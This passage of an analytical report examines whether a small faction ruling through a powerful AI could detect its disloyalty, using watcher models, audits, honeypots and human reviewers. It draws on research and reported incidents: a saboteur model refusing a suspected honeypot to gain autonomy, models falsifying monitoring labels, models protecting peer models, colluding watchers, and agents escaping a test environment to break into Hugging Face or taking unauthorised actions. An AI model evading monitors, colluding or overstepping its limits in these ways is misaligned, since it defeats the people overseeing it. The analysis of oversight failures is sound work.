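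The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge, but voting doesn't always work even that well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote.

Better watchers may share even more mistakes with the AI they watch. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

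*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A weak AI watching a strong one from the same family might therefore judge it too leniently, even if the watcher is loyal.

These studies are about honest mistakes on fixed questions. A disloyal AI that learned of a shared flaw could use it deliberately, and far more than 5.8% of its bad instructions could then get through.

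### Who looks after the watchers?

Someone has to certify that the watchers work, update them when the grid or the payment system changes, and replace them when they fall too far behind. The strong AI is the obvious candidate because it already does most of the forty's technical work, but it would then be maintaining its own watchers.

Large companies have a version of this problem too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an outside assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't yet scheme effectively. It warns that if AI helps build the monitors, evaluators and logging systems that later oversee AI, those systems are no longer an independent safeguard. A company can at least assign human engineers to review the code.

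*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets, and finds that automation could widen or narrow this gap. Automation can narrow the gap by giving people better monitoring tools. For the forty, automation would more likely widen it, because they would have to rely on the strong AI to tell them whether the tools work.

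Asking a different AI to certify the watchers may not be reliable. When Xu tried something similar, two leading models inspected an earlier version of the data-leak test and certified all 40 of its scenarios as sound. A simple statistical check then found a bias that both models had missed, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's own findings. Xu concludes that people should mechanically prove that such tests are sound instead of asking AI to audit them.

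The forty could also refuse to update their watchers. They could keep copies from before the coup on disks in a locked room and compare the running versions with them every week. This would protect the watchers from tampering, but the watchers would fall behind the strong AI. If a watcher and the strong AI start out evenly matched at some task, and the AI gains 100 Elo points on the watcher each year, the watcher's chance of winning drops from 50% to 36% after one year, 24% after two and 9% after four.

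Regular updates keep the watchers capable, but each one risks a permanent loss of control. Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated oversight. If each round has a probability p of failing for good, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) rounds. With an invented risk of 10% per update, that is about 6.6 updates. A faction that updates its watchers every six months would face even odds of having lost control after a little over three years. Updating once a year would stretch this to over six and a half years, if the risk per update stayed the same, but the faction would rely on older and weaker watchers between updates.

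Simple software could do some of the watching. Xu's 20-line program beat all nine language models at the job it was made for, and even a tiny team can read 20 lines. A rule that the drones may never fly over the forty's headquarters doesn't need an intelligent watcher and will seldom need updating. The forty could write and check a few dozen such rules themselves. But the rules would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of, and they would work only if the strong AI couldn't alter the information they depend on.

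### Buying from a second company

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The forty could have one company's AI run the grid and another company's AI watch it. This would help most clearly against secret loyalties, because an executive who hid one in the grid AI probably couldn't have put the same one into a competitor's product.

A second supplier does less about shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. If two watchers miss bad acts at rates p and q, and the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both miss the same act is

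p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With one way of reading the models' internal states, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two watchers each missed 10% of bad acts and their misses were correlated to this degree, both would miss 4.2% of bad acts if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

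Mixing model families had a smaller and less consistent benefit in the experiments. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another method, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made shared errors slightly more common. Each watcher's accuracy matters more than its family. Two watchers from the same family that each missed only 5% of false claims would both miss about 2%.

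Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The two companies' systems might also have compatible goals. Cotra warns that misaligned AI systems on opposing sides might cooperate, and this warning applies equally to a watcher and the AI it watches. Developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra thinks this training could easily create incentives to undermine human control. The two systems could cooperate even if their goals differed, because each might expect to get more from a deal with the other than from continuing to obey the forty.

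There is some evidence that models side with one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model in its tests, including models from several rival companies, sometimes acted against users' wishes in order to protect another model. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be imitation of human protectiveness, a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity." According to the evaluator METR, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents also coordinated without permission in July 2026.

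Still, a watcher and the AI it watches wouldn't automatically cooperate. Each would have to learn that the other was disloyal, communicate without the forty noticing, and trust the other to keep a bargain. Either might do better by reporting the other and taking over its job.

By a rough estimate, a second supplier still seems worth having. Suppose each company's AI has a 30% chance of being disloyal. If the watcher is a copy of the grid AI, both are disloyal 30% of the time, and they have every reason to work together. If the two companies' failures were independent, both AIs would be disloyal only 9% of the time. If similar training produced a correlation of 0.5, that would rise to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. If two disloyal AIs from different companies then cooperated half the time, the chance of a joint betrayal would be about 10%. So even if Cotra is largely right, a second supplier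 would cut that chance by about two thirds. It would not help if the watcher were loyal but too weak to notice what the grid AI was doing.

The forty may not find a suitable second supplier, though. Cotra points out that it is hard to keep several companies at the same level. If one pulled far ahead, the other's AI would be just another weak watcher. If the forty came to power through exclusive access to the best AI, their supplier may already be that far ahead. The strongest remaining supplier could well be foreign, and its AI might be secretly loyal to that supplier's government.

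Somebody also has to connect the watcher to the grid, install its updates and decide which system is right when the watcher and the grid AI disagree. If the forty leave that work to the grid AI, it will control what the watcher sees.

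## Could audits and honeypots reveal disloyalty?

A watcher has to judge every instruction as it comes. With audits and honeypots, the forty could try to learn their AI's goals before it acts. They would have time to think, and they could do most of the work on a copy that isn't connected to anything.

An audit can look for a secret loyalty that somebody planted in the AI, or for goals the AI acquired that nobody intended. The forty could lose their country to either, but the evidence for each is different.

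### Planted loyalties and accidental goals

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can look for a planted loyalty because it has to favour somebody in particular. Auditors can list the people the AI might secretly serve, invent situations in which one of them stands to gain, and run each situation again with a comparable person in that role. If the AI keeps treating the suspected beneficiary better, the auditors have evidence of a secret loyalty.

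The forty could write such a list in an afternoon, including themselves, the executives of the company that built the AI, a few dismissed engineers and some foreign governments. Suppose they test only their own members, and the comparison flags an innocent person 5% of the time. On average it would flag two innocent members, and there is an 87% chance that it would flag at least one. A company would respond with a second test, but people who have just seized a state together might respond with a purge. Any member who did plant a loyalty in the AI may also be helping to run the audit.

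Some loyalties are much easier to find than others. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a general political slant the easiest, since evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. A behaviour that lies dormant until a cue appears is harder to find. They worry most about a model that schemes for its principal in many kinds of situations without needing a cue, and they think models may become capable of this in the near future. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied one deliberately narrow loyalty. Questioning the model revealed nothing unless the auditors knew whom it served, and rarely revealed the loyalty even then, but checking the training data did reveal it.

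The forty might learn more from old training files and login records than from interviewing the AI, because anyone who plants a loyalty has to do it at a particular time, with particular data. If the forty took over the company that built the AI, they may have those records. But if earlier versions of the AI trained the current one, those versions probably wrote the records too.

Accidental goals leave no such trail. There is no principal to test for and nobody who might confess, so the auditors have to guess which goals the AI could have, and the possibilities are unlimited. An accidental goal could also lead to a planted loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a misaligned AI might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. The successor's loyalty would then have been planted by the system that the forty rely on to search the files.

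### How well do auditors do when someone knows the answer?

Nobody can check whether an ordinary audit has found an AI's real goals, because nobody knows what those goals are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic got around this by training a model to pursue an objective they had chosen and to keep it secret. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. It was a form of reward hacking, which means chasing high scores in training instead of the thing the scores are supposed to measure. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

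Anthropic's follow-up study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same puzzle to an AI auditor. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to solving it. Even so, the auditor succeeded in only 13% of its attempts. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. An AI auditor can also attempt the same puzzle repeatedly, which a human team can't do once it has learned the answer.

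Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Their AI auditor could make ten guesses per model, and at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool. Access to the model's internals mattered less than in the earlier test. The best tools used a second AI to produce varied prompts, and none of the tools that worked on the internals did as well. The researchers trained groups of models in different ways, and the auditor's success rate, averaged over all the tools, ranged from 51% on the easiest group to 22% on the hardest. The forty don't know how their AI would have become disloyal, so they can't tell which of these rates applies to them.

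The most encouraging result is in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs within two hours. The AI auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three. It had usually flagged the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations.

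Those saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team build models specifically to mislead a team of auditors, and the auditors did badly. They were given five models, two of which were concealing some of their abilities. After a combined 160 hours of work, they had classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that weren't hiding anything. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, about as many as they would have got by guessing at random.

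In all these exercises, someone had deliberately planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make it easier to find than a tendency that emerges more diffusely in training. The results are therefore better evidence about planted loyalties than about accidental goals, and they may overstate how well auditors would detect either.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the forty think there is a 20% chance that their AI is disloyal, and their audit catches 60% of disloyal systems and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. Out of 1,000 factions in this position, 200 have a disloyal AI, and the audit catches 120 and misses 80. Of the 800 with a loyal AI, the audit wrongly flags 40 and clears 760.

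Among the 840 systems with a clean result, 80 are therefore disloyal, so the forty should still see a 9.5% chance that theirs is disloyal. An alarm is correct in 120 of 160 cases, or 75%. A clean result roughly halves their original estimate of the chance of disloyalty, and an alarm nearly quadruples it.

The next table shows what happens if the audit catches fewer disloyal systems but still wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones.

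| Disloyal systems caught | Doubt after a clean result | Doubt after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 15.6% | 60% |
| 10% | 19.1% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row the audit flags loyal and disloyal systems equally often, so the forty learn nothing from it.

These rates are invented. The 60% is close to what the best tool achieved in *AuditBench*, but the 5% looks optimistic compared with the exercise in which the auditors flagged every innocent model. If the audit wrongly flagged 30% of loyal systems, an alarm would be right only a third of the time. The forty would have to decide on that basis whether to shut down their power grid, assuming they still could.

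The doubt left after a clean audit also depends on how sure the forty were beforehand. If they were 73% sure of their AI's loyalty after the handover, as in the earlier example of a patient AI, a clean audit would still leave them with about 13% doubt.

### Honeypots for an AI that already has the real thing

Models have become better at telling tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When one of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues received an improper request, it wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a honeypot and that refusing could earn it more autonomy for later sabotage. It then refused, and anyone who saw only the refusal would have judged that it passed the test. The forty could also read their AI's reasoning, but Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, didn't always put its thoughts about being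 tested into words.

After a seizure, another problem would remain even if the AI could never recognise a test. The AI in the example already flies the drones and clears the payments, so it has a real chance to rebel every day and so far has not taken it.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 AIs: 800 loyal, 100 disloyal and hasty, and 100 disloyal and patient. A hasty one takes the first good opportunity, real or staged. A patient one falls for a staged opportunity 5% of the time, and a loyal one never does. If a company tests each AI with one honeypot before any of them has real power, it exposes 105 of the 200 disloyal ones. Of the 895 that decline, 95 are disloyal, so the company's estimate of the chance that any one of them is disloyal falls from 20% to 10.6%.

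Now suppose that nobody ran that test, and each AI has instead spent a year running a country. The 100 hasty ones have already rebelled. The other 900 factions are still in power, and 100 of their AIs are disloyal, so each faction should have 11.1% doubt about its own AI's loyalty. If they now stage a honeypot, it exposes five more disloyal AIs, and doubt falls to 10.6% among the factions whose AI declines. Those factions end up exactly as confident as the company, but the honeypot has reduced their doubt by only half a percentage point, instead of more than nine. The rest of the reduction came from a year of real danger, which 100 factions didn't survive.

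The forty could try a better bait. An AI that already controls the drones gains nothing from finding one unguarded, but it might be tempted by a power it still lacks, such as control over its own retraining. Honeypots therefore work best alongside restricted permissions, because the forty can use any power they withhold as bait, and the tests become less informative as they hand more powers over.

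They could also try to get a patient AI to act early by telling it that they will replace it next month. As in the earlier example, an AI that is likely enough to be replaced does better by acting at once. But an AI that believes the announcement may ignore the staged opening and use the real drones. A company would run this test on an isolated copy. The forty could do the same, but their copy would have to believe that it was running a country.

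That would be very hard to arrange. The saboteurs in the Treutlein exercise mostly misbehaved on Anthropic's own work and on similar coding tasks, and the researchers concluded that such models would be difficult to tell from harmless ones without test material from the relevant setting. The researchers had plenty of this material because they could use records of real work at the company. The forty would need material from a country whose AI is in a position to take over, and their only record of anything similar is their own coup. A convincing rehearsal would need power flows, payments, camera footage and weather that stay consistent with one another for hours. The AI sees the real versions every day, so it would probably notice a mistake before the forty did. The forty could stage smaller temptations, such as a chance to falsify a repair report, but a patient AI has no reason to take a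 risk for so little.

### Who makes the tests?

The AI that the forty want to test is the system best able to simulate their country. It would probably also write the audit software, search the training data and summarise the results, just as it would maintain its own monitors.

AI companies have begun to rely on AI in a similar way. Treutlein and colleagues say that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write research code, monitor AI agents and help assess whether new models are aligned. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers, including cases where models falsified labels used for monitoring AI. If a disloyal AI built the forty's audit tools, it could reduce the share of disloyal systems they catch to 5%, the bottom row of the table. The forty would still believe the top row applied and would take a clean result as good news.

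Companies also have outsiders who can catch such a failure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's frequent remarks that it was being tested made the results unreliable. That refusal was useful to everyone who might otherwise have relied on a clean result. An auditor who works for the forty and reaches the same conclusion has to tell them that nobody knows whether their AI is loyal, and may prefer to report that it passed.

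*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get AI systems and the tools for evaluating them from different sources. Banerjee and Aarne want independent oversight even for political bias, which they consider the easiest kind of tampering to detect. The forty could still buy tools abroad, or hire foreign auditors at some risk, but nobody in their own country is left to repeat the work and disagree.

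A faction with the only AI of its kind also couldn't learn much from incidents elsewhere, and it might not survive a serious incident of its own. By contrast, in 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" without needing one of its own audits to fail. It cited the uncertainty created by recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

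### Testing copies without limit

The faction's ownership of the model is a good reply to many of these objections. The faction can inspect the model's internals without a company's permission. Unlike a dictator questioning a general, it can also make 1,000 copies, question each one differently and delete them all. Each copy starts with no memory of earlier interviews, so it can't learn from them or coordinate its answers with the other copies.

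If the audits were independent of one another, the reply would be nearly decisive. One clean result from the audit above would reduce 20% doubt to 9.5%, a second would reduce it to 4.2%, and a third to 1.8%.

But the copies all have the same goals and the same skill at hiding them, so whatever defeats the first audit is likely to defeat the second. Suppose this audit can never catch 60 of the 200 disloyal systems. Even if the forty repeated it until they had caught the other 140 and cleared up every false alarm, 60 of the remaining 860 systems would be disloyal. Repeating the audit would have lowered the chance that a remaining system was disloyal only from 9.5% to 7%.

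The false alarms would themselves be a nuisance. If 20 audits each wrongly flagged 5% of loyal systems, and their errors were independent, a loyal AI would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. The forty would need to decide before they saw the results how many alarms would count as a sign of disloyalty.

Ownership is more useful if the forty use it to try different kinds of audit. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) describe one promising kind in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They took models from *AuditBench* that had a planted behaviour and had learned to conceal it, collected their answers to ordinary questions, and trained "student" models on those answers. The students tended to pick up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Under the most direct questioning, the original models admitted their behaviour 22%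 of the time on average, and the students 65%. A blind AI auditor that saw three answers could identify at least the topic of the behaviour 38% of the time for the originals and 78% for the students.

The forty would want their student to be weaker than the AI, and the researchers see an advantage in two possible outcomes. If the student inherits the AI's disloyalty but is too weak to hide it, an audit of the student can expose the AI. If the student inherits only the AI's skills, the forty gain a more capable trusted model, which they badly need. The plan fails if the student inherits both the disloyalty and enough skill to conceal it.

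This method has been only partly tested. The students' gains largely disappeared when they didn't share the original's starting model, so the forty would need to have kept an early version of their own AI. The test models also needed little strategy to keep their secrets, and Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably evades audits through strategy. Models pressed to name a hidden goal also sometimes make one up. When the researchers copied a model with nothing planted in it, the student almost never admitted to 12 of the 14 behaviours, but it gave answers matching each of the other two up to 16.5% of the time.

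Full access also helps only if the copy on the auditors' machine is the AI that runs the country. If the AI manages the data centres, it could give them something else. Banerjee and Aarne suggest protecting models against swaps with checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file that no longer match if anyone alters the file. The program that calculates them can be small enough for the forty to check by hand, but they would have to run it on the machines that are actually balancing the grid. If the AI keeps learning on the job, it will also stop matching any checksum they recorded earlier.

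The forty could at least find out roughly how good their auditors are. Following Marks and colleagues, they could have two engineers plant a harmless quirk in some isolated copies of the AI and leave others alone, then ask a second pair to identify the altered ones. After a few dozen rounds, they would have their own detection and false alarm rates for planted behaviour, but not for accidental goals. The two pairs would have to keep the answers from each other and from the AI, which reviews the country's surveillance feeds, and this would have been much easier before the coup.

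## How many people does oversight need, and what can a small faction manage?

Watchers, audits and honeypots produce results that a person has to read and act on. AI companies have staff for this and can hire more when they fall behind, and outsiders sometimes point out what the companies have missed. The forty could therefore hope, at best, to do roughly as well as the companies did in 2026.

### What AI companies noticed, and when

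METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

The reassuring half of that finding depends on how a company would respond. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The forty have few people who could carry out either the investigation or the shutdown. METR also expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, though it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term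 power.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the incident on July 16, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on July 19. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. OpenAI later admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

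Another case was much less serious but took longer to come out. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions didn't rule out filling in forms. The police called Anthropic's delay in telling them "unacceptable".

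The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. Others included running commands on outside servers and accessing restricted data. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

The longest delay came in a separate set of four incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, when it was gathering material to share with METR and came across a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

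| What happened | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face announced it first, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert later | 6 days from the end of the break-in to OpenAI's alert |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 18 | Anthropic, which then told the police | 81 days until the police knew |
| Unauthorised access during a test, January | Anthropic, while preparing files for an outside evaluator | About 7 months |

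Outsiders helped with two of the three discoveries. Hugging Face was free to announce that someone had attacked it, and METR had asked for files that Anthropic then had to collect. If the forty's AI took money from a bank, the bank's managers might be afraid to complain, and any complaint would probably pass through the AI's own systems.

### What it takes to look back

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could have run such a search, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it.

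At ten minutes per transcript, the second stage would have taken people 1.5 million hours, or 13 years for forty people working eight hours every day. Anthropic could use Claude to investigate Claude because its staff could check the results in other ways and METR was about to investigate the incidents independently. A faction of forty could also ask its AI to search its own records, but it would have nobody to repeat the search.

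Ten minutes might not be enough, either. The test runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could reach was a simulation. After a longer study, which included rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, Anthropic decided that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote, and that wanting to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its first analysis. A reviewer with 50,000 cases waiting would face much more pressure to accept the AI's explanation.

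Investigating one known incident is more manageable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. The agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages. At a minute each, the forty could read that many in less than four days, if they knew which messages to read and did nothing else. They are therefore much better placed to investigate a past incident than to notice one in progress, but an investigation would be of little use if the incident had already removed them from power.

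### One engineer and a million lines of code

Some projects already run with very little human supervision. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun belongs to Anthropic, and Sumner used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work. The original program had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it, but Claude did it in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

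At the busiest point, copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The change added more than a million lines. A careful reader who got through 200 lines an hour (an invented figure) would need about 625 working days to read them all. Sumner read samples of the output, looked for problems and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each line.

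This kind of supervision can work well. About two minutes into the first full run, the copies started undoing one another's work, and Sumner had them change how they saved files. Sumner also had a test suite of a million checks that people had built up for the old version, and it worked just as well on the new one. If the new code had failed those checks, Sumner could have thrown it away and kept the old program.

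The forty have no test suite for a country. They can check whether the lights are on, but even with a million checks they couldn't tell whether last night's changes to the grid were part of a plan to get rid of them. They also can't try out a new way of running the banks for 11 days before deciding whether to adopt it. One of their engineers could nominally supervise as much work as Sumner did and still have very little idea whether the AI was loyal.

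### Fifty thousand flags a day

In the earlier example of 10,000 instructions a day, somebody checked every one. More realistically, monitors would flag suspicious actions and people would review only those. Suppose the forty's AI takes 50 million actions a day, the monitors flag one in a thousand, and a person needs ten minutes to review each flag. That makes 50,000 flags and 500,000 minutes of work a day, enough to occupy about 1,040 reviewers for eight hours each. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the forty would have to employ about 1,700.

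These figures are illustrative, and a flag rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. The deliberately broad first stage of Anthropic's big search flagged about one transcript in 52. At that rate, the forty would need nearly 20,000 reviewers on duty each day.

If all forty did nothing but check flags, each could get through 48 a day. Together they would check 1,920, or 3.8%.

How bad this is depends on what the AI does. If it commits twenty separate harmful acts, the monitors flag all of them, and the forty choose which flags to check at random, their chance of checking at least one is

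1 − (1 − 0.0384)²⁰ ≈ 54%

If the AI commits a single decisive act, the overseers have only a 3.8% chance of checking it. They would also have to check it in time to stop it.

| People checking flags | Chance of checking a single decisive act | Chance of checking at least one of twenty acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 32% |
| 40 | 3.8% | 54% |
| 120 | 11.5% | 91% |
| 400 | 38.4% | More than 99.9% |
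| 1,042 | 100% | 100% |

A small team therefore has a fair chance of catching an AI that misbehaves often. But if an AI can take power in one step, the forty would need 521 reviewers to have an even chance of looking at that step.

The forty are also unlikely to check even 3.8% of flags, because they have to govern a country and few of them are engineers. If eight of them can understand the records and work on nothing else, they will check 0.8% of flags, and their chance of checking at least one of twenty harmful acts falls to 14%. A reviewer may also look at a harmful act and fail to recognise it. If that happened half the time, all forty would do no better than twenty perfect reviewers.

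The forty would be wrong to check flags in the order they arrive, because after ten days a new flag would have 250 days of work ahead of it. A trusted model could rank the flags instead, though with the weaknesses already described. If ranking made a harmful act ten times as likely to reach a person, the chance of checking a single decisive harmful act would rise to 38%. The forty could also set the monitors to flag only one action in 26,000, which would let them check every flag but leave many more suspicious actions unflagged.

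The faction could also concentrate on the drones and leave the rest to automatic checks. If the drones produced fewer than 1,900 flags a day, the forty people could review all of them. This is probably the best choice for so few people, since the drones could kill them within minutes. But the AI would then run the banks and the grid with almost no human supervision, and a faction that can't pay anyone or keep its headquarters powered may not last long either.

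### Who would take the job?

Plotters who need more overseers can't easily hire them. The commenter who argued that a handover is evidence of loyalty gave a reason, which is that most people oppose what the plotters are trying to do. Anyone overseeing an AI that is planning a coup has to see the plan, and most people who saw it would refuse to help or would warn somebody. Only committed supporters could do the job, and the plotters would have to identify them without approaching the wrong person.

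Larger teams also find it harder to keep a secret. If each overseer has one chance in a thousand of exposing the plot, a team of forty keeps it secret 96% of the time, but a team of 1,040 only 35%. To avoid exposure, the plotters have to keep the team small, so they have to trust the AI most when they give it the most dangerous job it has ever had.

After the coup, the faction no longer has a plot to keep secret, but most people may still want its forty members gone. An overseer who sees signs that the AI is about to remove the faction may decide not to report them. Some might even prefer the AI to the faction, especially if the AI is disloyal because it still cares about the constitution.

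The argument applies to some jobs more than others. An engineer who hates the government may still want hospitals to have power, and would report an AI that was about to cut it off. The forty could therefore use ordinary staff to check the grid for dangerous faults and the banks for missing money. They would have more trouble finding people to check the drones and the surveillance system, because the forty may have ordered the harm those systems do to the public. An honest reviewer of drone flights could hardly tell an AI's disloyal actions from ordered ones without knowing the forty's plans.

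Dividing the work would limit what each reviewer knew, and so how much damage a hostile reviewer could do. But it would also prevent anyone outside the forty from noticing that a change in the grid, a delayed payment and a drone patrol were part of the same plan.

### Fear and pay

Dictators have often found large numbers of people to do unpopular work. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height. The forty need 1,700 reviewers, about 4% of the number of agents the Securitate had. A state can afford their salaries, and it can threaten people who refuse the job.

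Reluctant reviewers would also be much better than none. If the forty recruited staff for every post and 30% of the recruits approved everything unread, a single decisive act would still have a 70% chance of being properly checked, compared with 3.8% if the forty worked alone. Even 80 recruits, too few to keep up with the flags, would raise the chance of checking at least one of twenty harmful acts from 54% to 91%.

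The forty could also catch lazy reviewers. If they slipped one made-up case a month into the work of each of their 1,700 reviewers, they would have to write about 57 a day, or one or two for each of the forty. A reviewer who approved everything would fail within a month. But this test has the same weakness as a honeypot, because a reviewer who worked conscientiously and planned to stay silent only during an actual AI takeover would pass every time.

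Fear can also make honest reviewers less useful. Nearly all of the 50,000 daily flags will be false alarms. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a strange instruction to the drones is the start of a takeover. The forty would want to hear about it at once. But if the last person to raise a false alarm lost their job or disappeared, the reviewer will probably keep quiet.

The forty must be able to pay and punish their reviewers, but in the example the AI clears the payments and checks the surveillance feeds. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that it is riskier to annoy the AI than to annoy the forty. To avoid this, the forty would have to pay reviewers in cash and rely on people to investigate and arrest them, which would require even more staff they have to trust.

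The forty can't simply threaten the AI instead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) points out that authoritarian states are practised at controlling people through punishment but can't imprison an AI agent or frighten it into a confession. Nor can they rely on loyalty to the party or the nation, which an AI can only imitate. Veitch probably goes too far in thinking it futile to try to motivate an AI, since one that weighs consequences may well respond to the prospect of retraining or replacement. But a secret police force has no experience of making that threat. The forty's traditional methods would work mainly on the people they hired to watch the AI, and historical rulers who depended on such people had problems that the report discusses later.

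### What a purge costs

Once the AI can do their jobs, the forty may want to remove some of their members. Each member has a claim to power and could join a counter-coup, so removing a few may make the rest feel safer, but it also leaves fewer people to oversee the AI. If half the forty were removed, the chance that the rest would check at least one of twenty harmful acts would fall from 54% to 32%, and the chance that they would check a single decisive act would fall from 3.8% to 1.9%.

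The damage could be much worse if the purge removes the people who are able to check the AI. Suppose only eight of the forty can read its records. Purging ten people at random would remove two of the eight on average. But the forty would choose people who seemed disloyal, and most of their evidence about one another comes from the surveillance system. A disloyal AI would have every reason to make the eight look guilty. The forty might purge everyone who could have caught it and believe they had become more secure.

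The purge would also discourage survivors from questioning the AI's reports, since anyone who did so would be questioning the evidence against those already purged and may look like an accomplice. Those who remain will probably be the people who agreed with the leader, trusted the AI or kept their doubts to themselves.

A purge is sometimes justified. One of the forty may really have planted a secret loyalty in the AI, and leaving that person in charge of the audits would be worse than losing an engineer. The forty could reduce the risk by refusing to act on evidence that came only from the AI, and by training a replacement before removing anyone who could read its records. Both precautions take time, and people who think a colleague is about to have them arrested may not want to wait.

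### Learning about the country through the AI

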